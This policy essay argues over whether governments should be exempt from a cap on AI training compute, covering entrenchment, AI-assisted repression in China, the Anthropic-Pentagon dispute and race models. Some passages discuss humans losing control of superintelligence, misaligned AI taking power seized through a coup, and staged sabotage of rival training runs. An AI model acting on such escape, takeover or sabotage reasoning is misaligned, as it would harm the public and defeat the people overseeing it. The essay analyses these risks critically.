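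Even an exactly copied goal may also be interpreted differently in a new situation. Christians have preserved the text of the Bible for centuries and still divided into thousands of churches over what it means. A digital system could preserve the interpreter of a goal as well as its wording. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could keep a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and regularly replace its AI workforce with fresh copies. That should prevent gradual drift, but the workforce would lose what it had learned at each replacement, and a regime that can't adapt may be easier for a rival to beat.

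A ruler doesn't have to solve all of this at the start. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenchment turns into a longer one because leaders who can stay in power for a decade can use that time to develop better ways of keeping it.

A regime is much more likely to last if its risk of falling keeps shrinking. With a constant 20% risk each decade, it has an 11% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every decade, the regime has about a 65% chance of never falling. If the risk shrinks more slowly, to 10%, 6.7% and 5% in the next three decades and so on, the regime will certainly fall eventually, but it still has about a one-in-three chance of lasting a thousand years.

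In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects to calling such rule permanent. He thinks even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. This is a reasonable objection to the word "forever", but it doesn't help people living under the regime before then. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a global totalitarian regime would be a grave problem even if it weren't literally permanent and a successful revolution stayed possible but very unlikely.

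Estimates of this risk are little more than guesses. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1%. Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2008, gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% a century, so the two figures are closer than they look. Caplan's figure is nearly two decades old, and he didn't base it on a forecast of AI progress.

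MacAskill is more worried about lasting effects in general. His Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists AGI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power among the events that could shape the very long term and are fairly likely within our lifetimes. But an AGI-enforced institution need not be a dictatorship. For example, two democracies could use AI to enforce a treaty they both came to regret.

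### What a state exemption would add

A cap that exempted one government would give it the exclusive legal right to train models above the limit. Companies, like latecomer countries, would have to wait years for better methods to make up the difference, while the government went on training larger models. Without a cap, competitors can at least try to close such a gap.

The exempt government could also decide what its models refuse to do. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which the company uses in training, forbids the model to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power. Anthropic compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation such attempts have historically needed, and wants it to refuse such requests even from Anthropic.

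If this training works, it could be a stronger check than conscience in a human army, because every copy of the model would refuse. If it fails, or if the developer leaves the rule out, it's possible that no copy would. A government training its own model could omit the rule, and current laws on large training runs wouldn't stop a defence agency from doing so. Most democracies, by contrast, require their soldiers to refuse clearly illegal orders.

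A government might have respectable reasons to reject Anthropic's version. Commanders need to know that a system will work in a war, and a model could misjudge whether an order was legitimate. It is also odd for a private company to decide when an army's models should refuse orders. These objections don't rule out a public alternative. A legislature could, for example, require military models to refuse unlawful orders and appoint inspectors with security clearances to test them.

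The inspectors would have to be independent of the people giving the orders. Stix and colleagues recommend that AI companies set up a board to oversee internal use, limit who can reach the strongest systems, and share information about them with government agencies. They note that many of the same concerns would apply to a government project, but there the government would be reporting to itself. A court or a legislative committee that included opposition members would be a better choice to receive the information.

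An exemption also outlasts the leader who obtained it, so voters who trust the current president with a secret model would also be giving it to the next one. Countries without independent courts or free elections could claim an exemption on the same grounds as other countries, and they would have no outside inspectors.

### Rival states, suppliers and companies

Other powerful countries are an obvious obstacle to a regime that wants to rule the world. They might also catch up, unless the leader's advantage compounds. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which growth keeps accelerating, so that an economy's size at time *t* is e^(*t*²). If one country is a single unit of time ahead on the same path, the ratio between the two economies is

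e^((*t* + 1)²) / e^(*t*²) = e^(2*t* + 1)

which is about 20 when *t* is 1 and about 150 when *t* is 2. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant. Nobody knows whether AI would make an economy grow like this, and a rival with nuclear weapons could remain dangerous even if its economy were far smaller.

A ruler can be secure at home without defeating foreign rivals. The Kim family has governed North Korea since 1948, next door to a far richer democracy. Rivals therefore stop a regime from expanding more reliably than they shorten its rule. They can even help it last, because would-be dictators use foreign enemies to justify extraordinary powers, as Herb Kahler, a reader who replied to Caplan on Econlib, observed. He noted that a world government would lack this excuse. If several great powers had exempt AI programmes, each would have it.

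A ruler's dependence on suppliers is a better reason for doubt. Advanced chips come from a supply chain that spans several countries, and a regime would also need electricity, spare parts and engineers, who could sabotage the systems. Police are also harder to replace than office workers, because robots that could do most police work would need factories, fuel and repairs. So for now, a ruler would still need a coalition, though it could be smaller.

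This protection could weaken over time. Chips keep working for years after a supplier stops selling them, which might be long enough to build a domestic chip industry. According to Stix and colleagues, AI companies have a strong incentive to automate the work of AI researchers because it is the scarcest and most valuable labour. A government would have the same incentive, and also a political reason to automate this work, since automated researchers couldn't resign.

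Companies may be more likely than governments to hold the strongest AI, because they train most of it now. Scher and colleagues were writing about a private company when they said they expected between one and ten people to control the first superintelligence. A company would have technical control but no army or police force. A government already has an army and police, but it usually faces courts, elections and a legislature that a company doesn't. It isn't obvious which is worse, and a partnership could be worse than either if the government supplied the force and the company let it avoid public scrutiny.

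But this is mainly an argument against having no cap. Once a cap limits companies, the exempt government replaces them as the most likely owner of the strongest new systems.

### Whether a ruler could control the system

Anthony Aguirre, who proposed the 10²⁷ FLOP limit, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that superintelligence would absorb power rather than grant it, so it would not make anyone a dictator for long. In his view, humans would be too slow to supervise a system that thought much faster and understood far more. Checking its work would sacrifice some of the speed that made it useful, so competition would push them to check less. The person nominally in charge would be unable to keep up, like a chief executive whose staff did months of work between meetings.

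An AI workforce running at 50 times human speed would do 50 days' work every day. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the effect of such speed by imagining the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. President Kennedy would then have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban Missile Crisis. A ruler with so little time might sign whatever the system recommended, and it would be hard to say whether the ruler or the AI was in charge.

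Speed alone doesn't prove that control is impossible. Shareholders control companies they barely understand, although they have courts and accountants to help them. A ruler could use trusted AI systems to supervise other AI systems, but the supervisors would first need to be trustworthy. If Aguirre is right about superintelligence, the lock-in that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe could still happen, but the goals that lasted might not be the ruler's.

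The main arguments against a state exemption conflict. The safety argument assumes that nobody can reliably control a sufficiently capable system, while the argument about entrenched rulers assumes that somebody can. Both assumptions can't be true of the same system at the same time, so counting both arguments at full strength overstates the case against an exemption.

They can still be combined, because nobody knows in advance which kind of system a project will produce. Suppose an exempt project has a 60% chance of building a system that its owners can control. If they can, there is a 5% chance that they use it to entrench themselves. If they can't, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe. The total risk is

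0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 3% + 8% = 11%

Adding 5% and 20% would give 25%, more than twice as much. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any others. Better alignment research would make the second danger less likely and the first more likely by the same amount, so it would make an exemption safer overall only if a controllable system in that government's hands was less dangerous than an uncontrollable one.

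A ruler's control over an AI system may also depend on how capable the system is. He might be able to control a model good enough to run a police force, but not one capable enough to run a whole economy. He could then entrench himself with the weaker model and lose control later, after building the stronger one.

Using AI to seize power may also increase the risk of a takeover by the AI itself. In a comment on *AI-Enabled Coups*, one reader argued that a person who seized power this way would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take that power instead. The plotters would have to trust the system to carry out the seizure, and they couldn't easily bring in other people to watch it without revealing the plot. This secrecy would keep soldiers and officials from stopping the ruler or noticing that the ruler had lost control to the AI.

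## What has been observed of AI and repression

No ruler has had an AI system that could replace an army or a civil service yet, so the claims about coups and lock-in are predictions. But governments have used simpler AI for years to recognise faces, combine police records and censor posts, and researchers have tried to measure the effects. Most of the evidence comes from China.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

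Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, asked whether facial recognition helps Chinese local governments prevent protest. They collected records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, which software had extracted from news reports, and nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts. In about 28,000 of the contracts, police and other public-security agencies hired facial-recognition firms. One city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system covering at least 30 million people, roughly the population of the province.

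The study compared prefectures, which average about 4 million people each. When a prefecture had about 18 more episodes of unrest than usual in one quarter (one standard deviation), its public-security agencies signed roughly 0.7 more facial-recognition contracts in the next quarter; the average was 1.7. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

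This makes it hard to tell whether the technology works. If police buy more of it where they expect trouble, well-equipped places will have more protests even if it is effective. Beraja and colleagues get around this with the weather, which affects whether people protest, especially on days when people elsewhere in China are protesting too. An algorithm chose the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted unrest. The researchers then checked whether protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in places where the police already had more facial recognition:

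unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (AI × weather) + controls

With all the controls included and every variable measured in standard deviations, *b* is 0.95 and *c* is −0.27. One standard deviation of protest-friendly weather raises unrest by 0.95 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, but by 0.68, or 28% less, in a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI.

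The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2% to 54%, so the data fit a trivial effect about as well as a very large one. In average weather, extra facial recognition made almost no difference to unrest.

Two checks make the result more believable. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or more modern local governments. High-resolution cameras alone didn't reduce unrest either, but a one-standard-deviation increase in cameras and facial recognition together cut the weather's effect on unrest by well over half. Prefectures with more of both had more unrest in average weather, perhaps because the police first equip places prone to unrest.

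A year after police departments bought facial recognition, they were hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that AI reduces a ruler's dependence on the police, although the departments still needed many people.

The study also found that repression helped the firms involved. Within two years of winning a security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses.

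The unrest data come from news about a country that censors its press, so censorship may have distorted them. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and that the results look similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity. This eases the concern, but if surveillance made witnesses more reluctant to talk to reporters, the data would miss some unrest that still occurred. The researchers also warn against concluding that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

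### Whether surveillance leads to repression or follows it

Fewer protests could mean that the police deterred people or arrested them. The political scientist Xu Xu looked at arrests directly in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021). Xu theorizes that a ruler who can't identify his opponents has to keep everybody fairly content, for instance with public services. Once surveillance identifies his opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

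Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a national police information network that China began building around 2000. Counties joined at different times, so he could compare changes in counties that had joined with changes in those that had not. For example, if arrests rose by five in the first group and by two in the second over the same period, this method would attribute three arrests to the network. After joining, counties spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods.

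The last result fits the selectorate model, in which a ruler who needs fewer people's support builds fewer clinics. The method assumes that the two groups of counties would otherwise have changed in the same way. That might be wrong if the government first connected the counties it was most worried about. The network also predates modern AI, so the study is about the effects of giving police better information through any technology.

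In Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities seem to have decided on repression before they used technology to choose the targets. From 2017 they detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims. The police used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from checkpoints, phones and official records. According to a leaked bulletin, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

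In Xinjiang, software probably affected the scale and speed of repression more than the decision to begin it. The government decided to set up the camps, and it could have filled them using informants and paper lists, as other governments have. But it is difficult to imagine officials working through 24,000 names in a week without automated help.

International comparisons also leave cause and effect unclear. In *The Digital Dictators* (2020), Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright reported that 37 of 91 dictatorships collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that the survivors had used more digital repression on average. Digital repression may help keep dictators in power, or rich, well-organised dictatorships may simply last longer and be able to afford better computers.

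### Exports of surveillance technology

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) extended the work on China to international trade. It identified 1,636 AI trade deals between 2008 and 2021, mostly through company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, closely followed by the United States with 215.

Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI than other countries, averaging 18.2 deals each against 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. Those countries bought a lot of it only relative to their purchases of other advanced technology, such as robots. They also relied more on China, which supplied about 26% of their deals and 9% of those in mature democracies.

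Autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance technology from China in years of domestic unrest. Their purchases of other advanced Chinese technology didn't rise in those years, and mature democracies showed no such pattern. Some governments seem to buy surveillance technology because they fear their own citizens.

It is much less clear whether surveillance equipment works for the governments that buy it. The purchases coincided with a broader decline in democratic institutions, but a government already dismantling those institutions would want such equipment anyway. The data also count very different deals equally, such as a "safe city" system that Huawei supplied to Laos and security equipment for a bridge between Hong Kong and mainland China.

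### The dictator's information problem

Xu's theory assumes that surveillance gives a ruler the information he needs. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could leave him worse informed. People who fear punishment don't say what they think, and officials who fear blame report good news. A model trained on their posts and reports will learn the distorted picture and present it as analysis. If the ruler acts on it and punishes anyone who objects, the next data will be more distorted.

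The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using data on censorship in China. An AI censor was less accurate when there had been more censorship and repression, because people had stopped writing the kind of text it needed for training. It did especially badly in crises, when people suddenly said what they thought. More data of the same kind didn't easily solve the problem, but text from freer countries helped.

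Xu's work and that of Farrell's group partly concern different kinds of information. A camera can recognise a protester who has never expressed an honest opinion online, and a phone reveals its location whatever its owner believes. Fear therefore hides what the public wants more than it hides where a particular person was. A ruler with good surveillance but bad information about public opinion might be very effective at arresting people while pursuing policies that provoke more opposition.

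In November 2022, after a fire in Ürümqi killed at least ten people, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite widespread camera surveillance. Participants later said that the police had traced them through phone data. But surveillance had not prevented the protests, and within weeks the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions.

A regime can also fall despite extensive surveillance. By 1989, East Germany's Stasi had about 90,000 employees and perhaps twice as many informants, together roughly one person in 60. The regime collapsed that autumn because its leaders were unwilling to shoot large crowds and the Soviet Union wouldn't rescue them. An automated army might have saved the regime, but better surveillance alone probably wouldn't have.

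### Censorship and persuasion with language models

Language models could make censorship more thorough, because they can recognise sarcasm and historical allusions that a list of banned words would miss. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese database of 133,000 pieces of text meant for a language model that would flag politically sensitive material, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. Nobody has established who built the system. The leak is good evidence that somebody in China was working on such a tool, but it doesn't show whether the tool worked better than older ones.

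A government can also control what chatbots tell people. Pan and Xu compared Chinese and American models in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) and found that the Chinese models refused questions about Chinese politics far more often. The difference may come partly from censored training data and partly from deliberate restrictions, so refusals alone don't show how much the government intervened.

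Propaganda might become more persuasive too. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI beat debate champions at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But the setting matters. In an experiment with 3,160 participants, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) had a chatbot covertly argue against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

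Neither experiment involved a government that had also silenced the newspapers, controlled the schools and spent years repeating the same message, so the results don't show whether state propaganda works. Propaganda under a dictatorship also may not need to persuade anyone. The political scientist Haifeng Huang has argued that heavy-handed propaganda can signal a regime's strength even when people don't believe it, because only a strong government could force everyone to sit through it.

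Even if open argument is much more effective, a ruler would still have to get people to take part in the conversation. This might be easy if everyone used one official chatbot for homework, health advice and benefit claims, but nobody has tested it.

### Surveillance models and the compute cap

The facial-recognition systems in these studies need very little training compute. For a model that processes images, a reasonable estimate is:

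training compute ≈ 3 × operations per image × images × passes through the data

As with language models, adjusting the model takes about twice as much computation as running it, which gives the 3. A common research design with 100 layers uses about 24 billion operations per image. WebFace42M, a large public dataset, has about 42 million pictures of faces, and developers might go through it 20 times:

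3 × (24 × 10⁹) × (42 × 10⁶) × 20 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That training run needs about 1/16,000 of the compute allowed by the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the MIRI draft, and about 1/165 of the level at which inspectors would have to approve a run. A government with a hundred times as many photographs would still be below the approval level. One H100 running at 40% of its rated speed could finish the original run in less than two days.

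Running the model takes even less compute than training it. The system doesn't need retraining to recognise a new person, because it only converts a photograph into a list of numbers and compares that list with others. On the same assumptions, a single H100 could process one picture of each of the 30 million people in the Heilongjiang contract in about half an hour. The expensive parts of mass surveillance are the cameras, records and police.

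Language models need more compute, but a cap on training compute would not stop censors from using them. Llama 3 8B, which anyone can download, took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Using it to process a billion 100-token posts a day would take 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP a day, at 2 operations per parameter for each token. About 47 H100s could handle that at 40% of their rated speed. Inspectors would monitor a cluster that large under the MIRI draft, but the draft doesn't limit inference.

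A training cap would leave the tools in these studies almost untouched, whether or not it bound governments. A cap low enough to stop facial recognition would require policing training runs that use a single chip for a weekend. Limits on what police may collect and whom they may track, along with export controls on surveillance equipment, would do more to stop the kind of repression researchers have observed.

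A cap could still matter for systems that don't exist yet, such as one that could investigate millions of people from start to finish without a detective. But *AI-tocracy* and Xu's study are only weak evidence about such systems. They show that at least one authoritarian government buys tools that help it control people, and probably gets some benefit from them. That makes it more plausible that such a government would use much stronger AI the same way, but the studies don't show how much stronger its rule would become.

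### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Democracies use some of the same technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites material on both live facial recognition by British police and predictive policing in Xinjiang. A democracy should differ in that someone can refuse or object, and in 2026 the US government had a dispute with one of its AI suppliers over the ability to do so.

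Defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

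The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that AI had enabled forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch suppliers.

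Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche later put the government's position more bluntly, writing in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that control of the military belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

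The disagreement was over who should decide when a lawful use of Claude is unacceptable. The department was not asking for permission to break the law, and the court record doesn't show that it used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. But the law can permit a lot. American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers that they would generally need a warrant to demand from a phone company. A capable model could turn such data into profiles of millions of people.

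On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, later said that Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses had prompted the designation.

The government had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. Congress wrote the law in that case for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. The court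 found this hard to reconcile with a message that an official sent Amodei about a new contract the day after the formal designation, saying "we are very close here".

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected to the decision on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. He argued that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This worry is reasonable, because a commander wouldn't want to argue about contract terms in the middle of an operation. But it is a reason for the department to buy from someone else, which the court said it was free to do, and not a reason to make a company that supplies parts to the army stop using Claude in its accounts department.

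The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September, Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing functions the department considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

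For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

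Both courts were deciding how the government may treat a supplier, not whether it may use AI to watch Americans. Anthropic's refusal also didn't prevent the uses it objected to, since Hegseth said he had other vendors, much as the Chinese army had other generals to turn to in 1989. The restrictions Anthropic was defending were weak to begin with, because the company could neither see what the department typed into Claude nor shut the model down.

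The refusal did make the disagreement public and gave two courts a reason to examine what officials had done. If the Pentagon had trained the model itself, there would have been no supplier to object and no contract to sue over. A compute cap that exempted the Pentagon would give it a strong reason to train its own models, since they could be larger than any a company could legally offer.

Binding the Pentagon to the cap wouldn't settle the dispute either, because the models at issue already exist. The Congressional Research Service notes that some lawmakers want Congress to set rules for the department's use of AI and autonomous weapons. A law against mass surveillance of Americans would apply no matter which model the department used or who trained it.

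## The argument for letting governments train above the cap

Most people who want governments to build very powerful AI doubt that a compute cap would work, so they are not asking for an exemption from one. But a government that wanted an exemption would give the same reasons they do for building such AI.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists to describe how a national project might operate. Under this plan, the United States would delay China's progress and protect American laboratories against spies before pushing toward superintelligence. The Department of Energy would probably supervise, but companies would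 do most of the work, because officials told Harris and Harris that the government would run the project badly. Private investors would have to pay for much of it. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget.

An exemption for governments would be much broader than it sounds. If the leading AI companies trained models for the government under its direction, they would count as state actors, and the exemption would cover the companies the cap was meant to stop.

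### A rival that cheats

The simplest reason for an exemption is that another country might break the rules. Harris and Harris report that none of the national-security professionals they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They point out that Russia spent years violating the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. They thought an agreement would need technology such as tamper-proof monitoring built into chips, and that this was years away.

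If a rival might train above the cap, whether a country should do the same depends on how dangerous the training is. Suppose two countries would each lose 100 points in a catastrophe. A country that trains alone and avoids a catastrophe gains 20 points, and its rival loses 40. If both train, neither gains an advantage, and the risk of catastrophe is higher than if only one does. A country training alone with a 10% risk of catastrophe has an expected score of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 points. The table gives country A's expected score first and B's second.

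| Country A | Country B | Each project has a 10% risk | Each project has a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the cap | Keeps the cap | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Trains above it | Keeps the cap | +8, −46 | −10, −55 |
| Keeps the cap | Trains above it | −46, +8 | −55, −10 |
| Trains above it | Trains above it | −19, −19 | −44, −44 |

At a 10% risk, each country does better by training, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both train and score −19, although both would prefer 0. At 25%, a country would keep the cap if it thought its rival was less than 47% likely to be cheating secretly, and would otherwise train. Above 40%, training is a mistake even if the rival trains.

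These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why governments that disagree about the danger would struggle to keep an agreement. If A puts the risk at 25% and B puts it at 10%, B will train, and A, expecting this, will train too. Sanctions could help. For a government that puts the risk at 10%, a sanction of more than 8 points would remove the temptation to cheat first. If other countries had only a 50% chance of noticing, the sanction would have to exceed 16 points.

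An exemption doesn't solve this problem. If both countries have one, it makes the last row of the table legal. If only A has one, B would do better to refuse the treaty and race, at either level of risk.

A government can also respond to cheating without a permanent exemption. Under the general law of treaties, a serious breach by one member can entitle others to suspend their obligations. A country that had kept its large clusters could then finish a big training run in about a month, just as it could after withdrawing. An exemption would save that month, and probably also the longer time needed to rebuild a team with recent experience of large runs. The time saved could matter a lot if the cheater's lead grew quickly, or if nobody discovered a covert project until it was nearly finished.

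### Deterrence by sabotage

A government may also want powerful AI to deter rivals from using theirs. Harris and Harris say that a national project should develop "denial capabilities" to stabilise relations between the great powers, but the published version blacks out the details. A programme can only deter rivals who know about it, and knowing about it gives them a reason to start their own.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that countries can deter one another without winning the AI race. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Countries would hold back from seeking a decisive lead in AI because they would expect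 rivals to sabotage the project.

The rivals would start by spying. They could then quietly corrupt the training run or make chips fail more often, then openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments are already in this position, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and a bribed employee could still sabotage it.

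*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the dangerous capabilities that would trigger it, and because nobody could check that rivals had stopped. It also rejects an American Manhattan Project for AI, because China could see the site from space and would have good reason to attack it before the work was finished, whether China expected the project to succeed or to get out of control.

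Under MAIM, every government may train what it likes until a rival feels threatened enough to interfere, so it works rather like a cap whose level each government has to guess. A government could easily mistake an ordinary commercial training run for a bid for dominance. Sabotage also has to happen before a model is finished, because a missile can destroy a data centre but not copies of the finished model stored elsewhere. If the attackers only corrupt a training run, the developer may be able to restart it from a saved version.

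Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments agree in advance on what each kind of attack would mean, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. The more of these steps governments took, the more MAIM would resemble a treaty. A compute limit could provide the numerical threshold that MAIM lacks, and the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to respect it. MAIM is therefore a better argument for enforcing a cap than for exempting anyone from it.

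### Studying dangerous models before rivals build them

Some research may require very capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was writing about companies, but an intelligence agency could make the same argument for training a model above the cap, because it would want to know what such a model could do before it had to defend against one. Harris and Harris, for example, want the United States to prepare for a Chinese superintelligence that China cannot control.

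The agency could first learn a lot from existing models, since many are already well above the MIRI limit. It would need an exemption only to study stronger ones. The treaty banning biological weapons is a fair precedent because it allows research for protective purposes, but such research can itself be dangerous. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Defensive AI research has a similar problem, because a model trained to show what a rival's hacking system could do can also be used for hacking.

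### Accountability that companies lack

Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that "the function of the Board is to pretend to oversee the company". Harris and Harris want a national project to answer to elected representatives. Several people would have to approve major decisions, and overseers would talk directly to the researchers instead of relying on managers.

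Harris and Harris acknowledge that security would require a small group to keep the most important information to itself, and that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. A winner could also use the system to escape oversight, which is the danger of entrenchment described earlier.

A government can make AI companies more accountable by supervising them. Its democratic mandate is a good reason to let it set rules for training large models, but not enough reason to let it train models it considers too dangerous for anyone else to train.

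### Whether great powers would give up a military option

A more practical argument is that governments would never sign an agreement that didn't exempt them. Hendrycks and colleagues don't support an exemption, but their doubts about voluntary restraint give some reason to believe this. If armed forces insist on keeping the option to train above the cap, a treaty that limits only companies might be the best available.

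Great powers have given up some weapons. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023. But generals had never relied much on biological weapons, and the United States still had nuclear ones. None of the five recognised nuclear powers has disarmed. The sceptics are probably right if governments think of superintelligence as they think of nuclear weapons, but the precedents are less discouraging if governments come to see it as something that could kill their own citizens no matter who built it.

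A treaty that exempts governments could still be worthwhile if it ended the race between companies, but it could also just replace that race with one between governments.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Because precautions slow a team down, its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

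A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The team will keep cutting until the gain equals the loss:

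(*ε*/*µ*) × *s* × *e* = *ε*/*n*

which gives

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. If the formula gives 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. Adding teams makes disaster more likely, because each team has less chance of winning by playing safe and so has less to lose by cutting corners.

The next table uses the model's formulas with *µ* = 1, which means that abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

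| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

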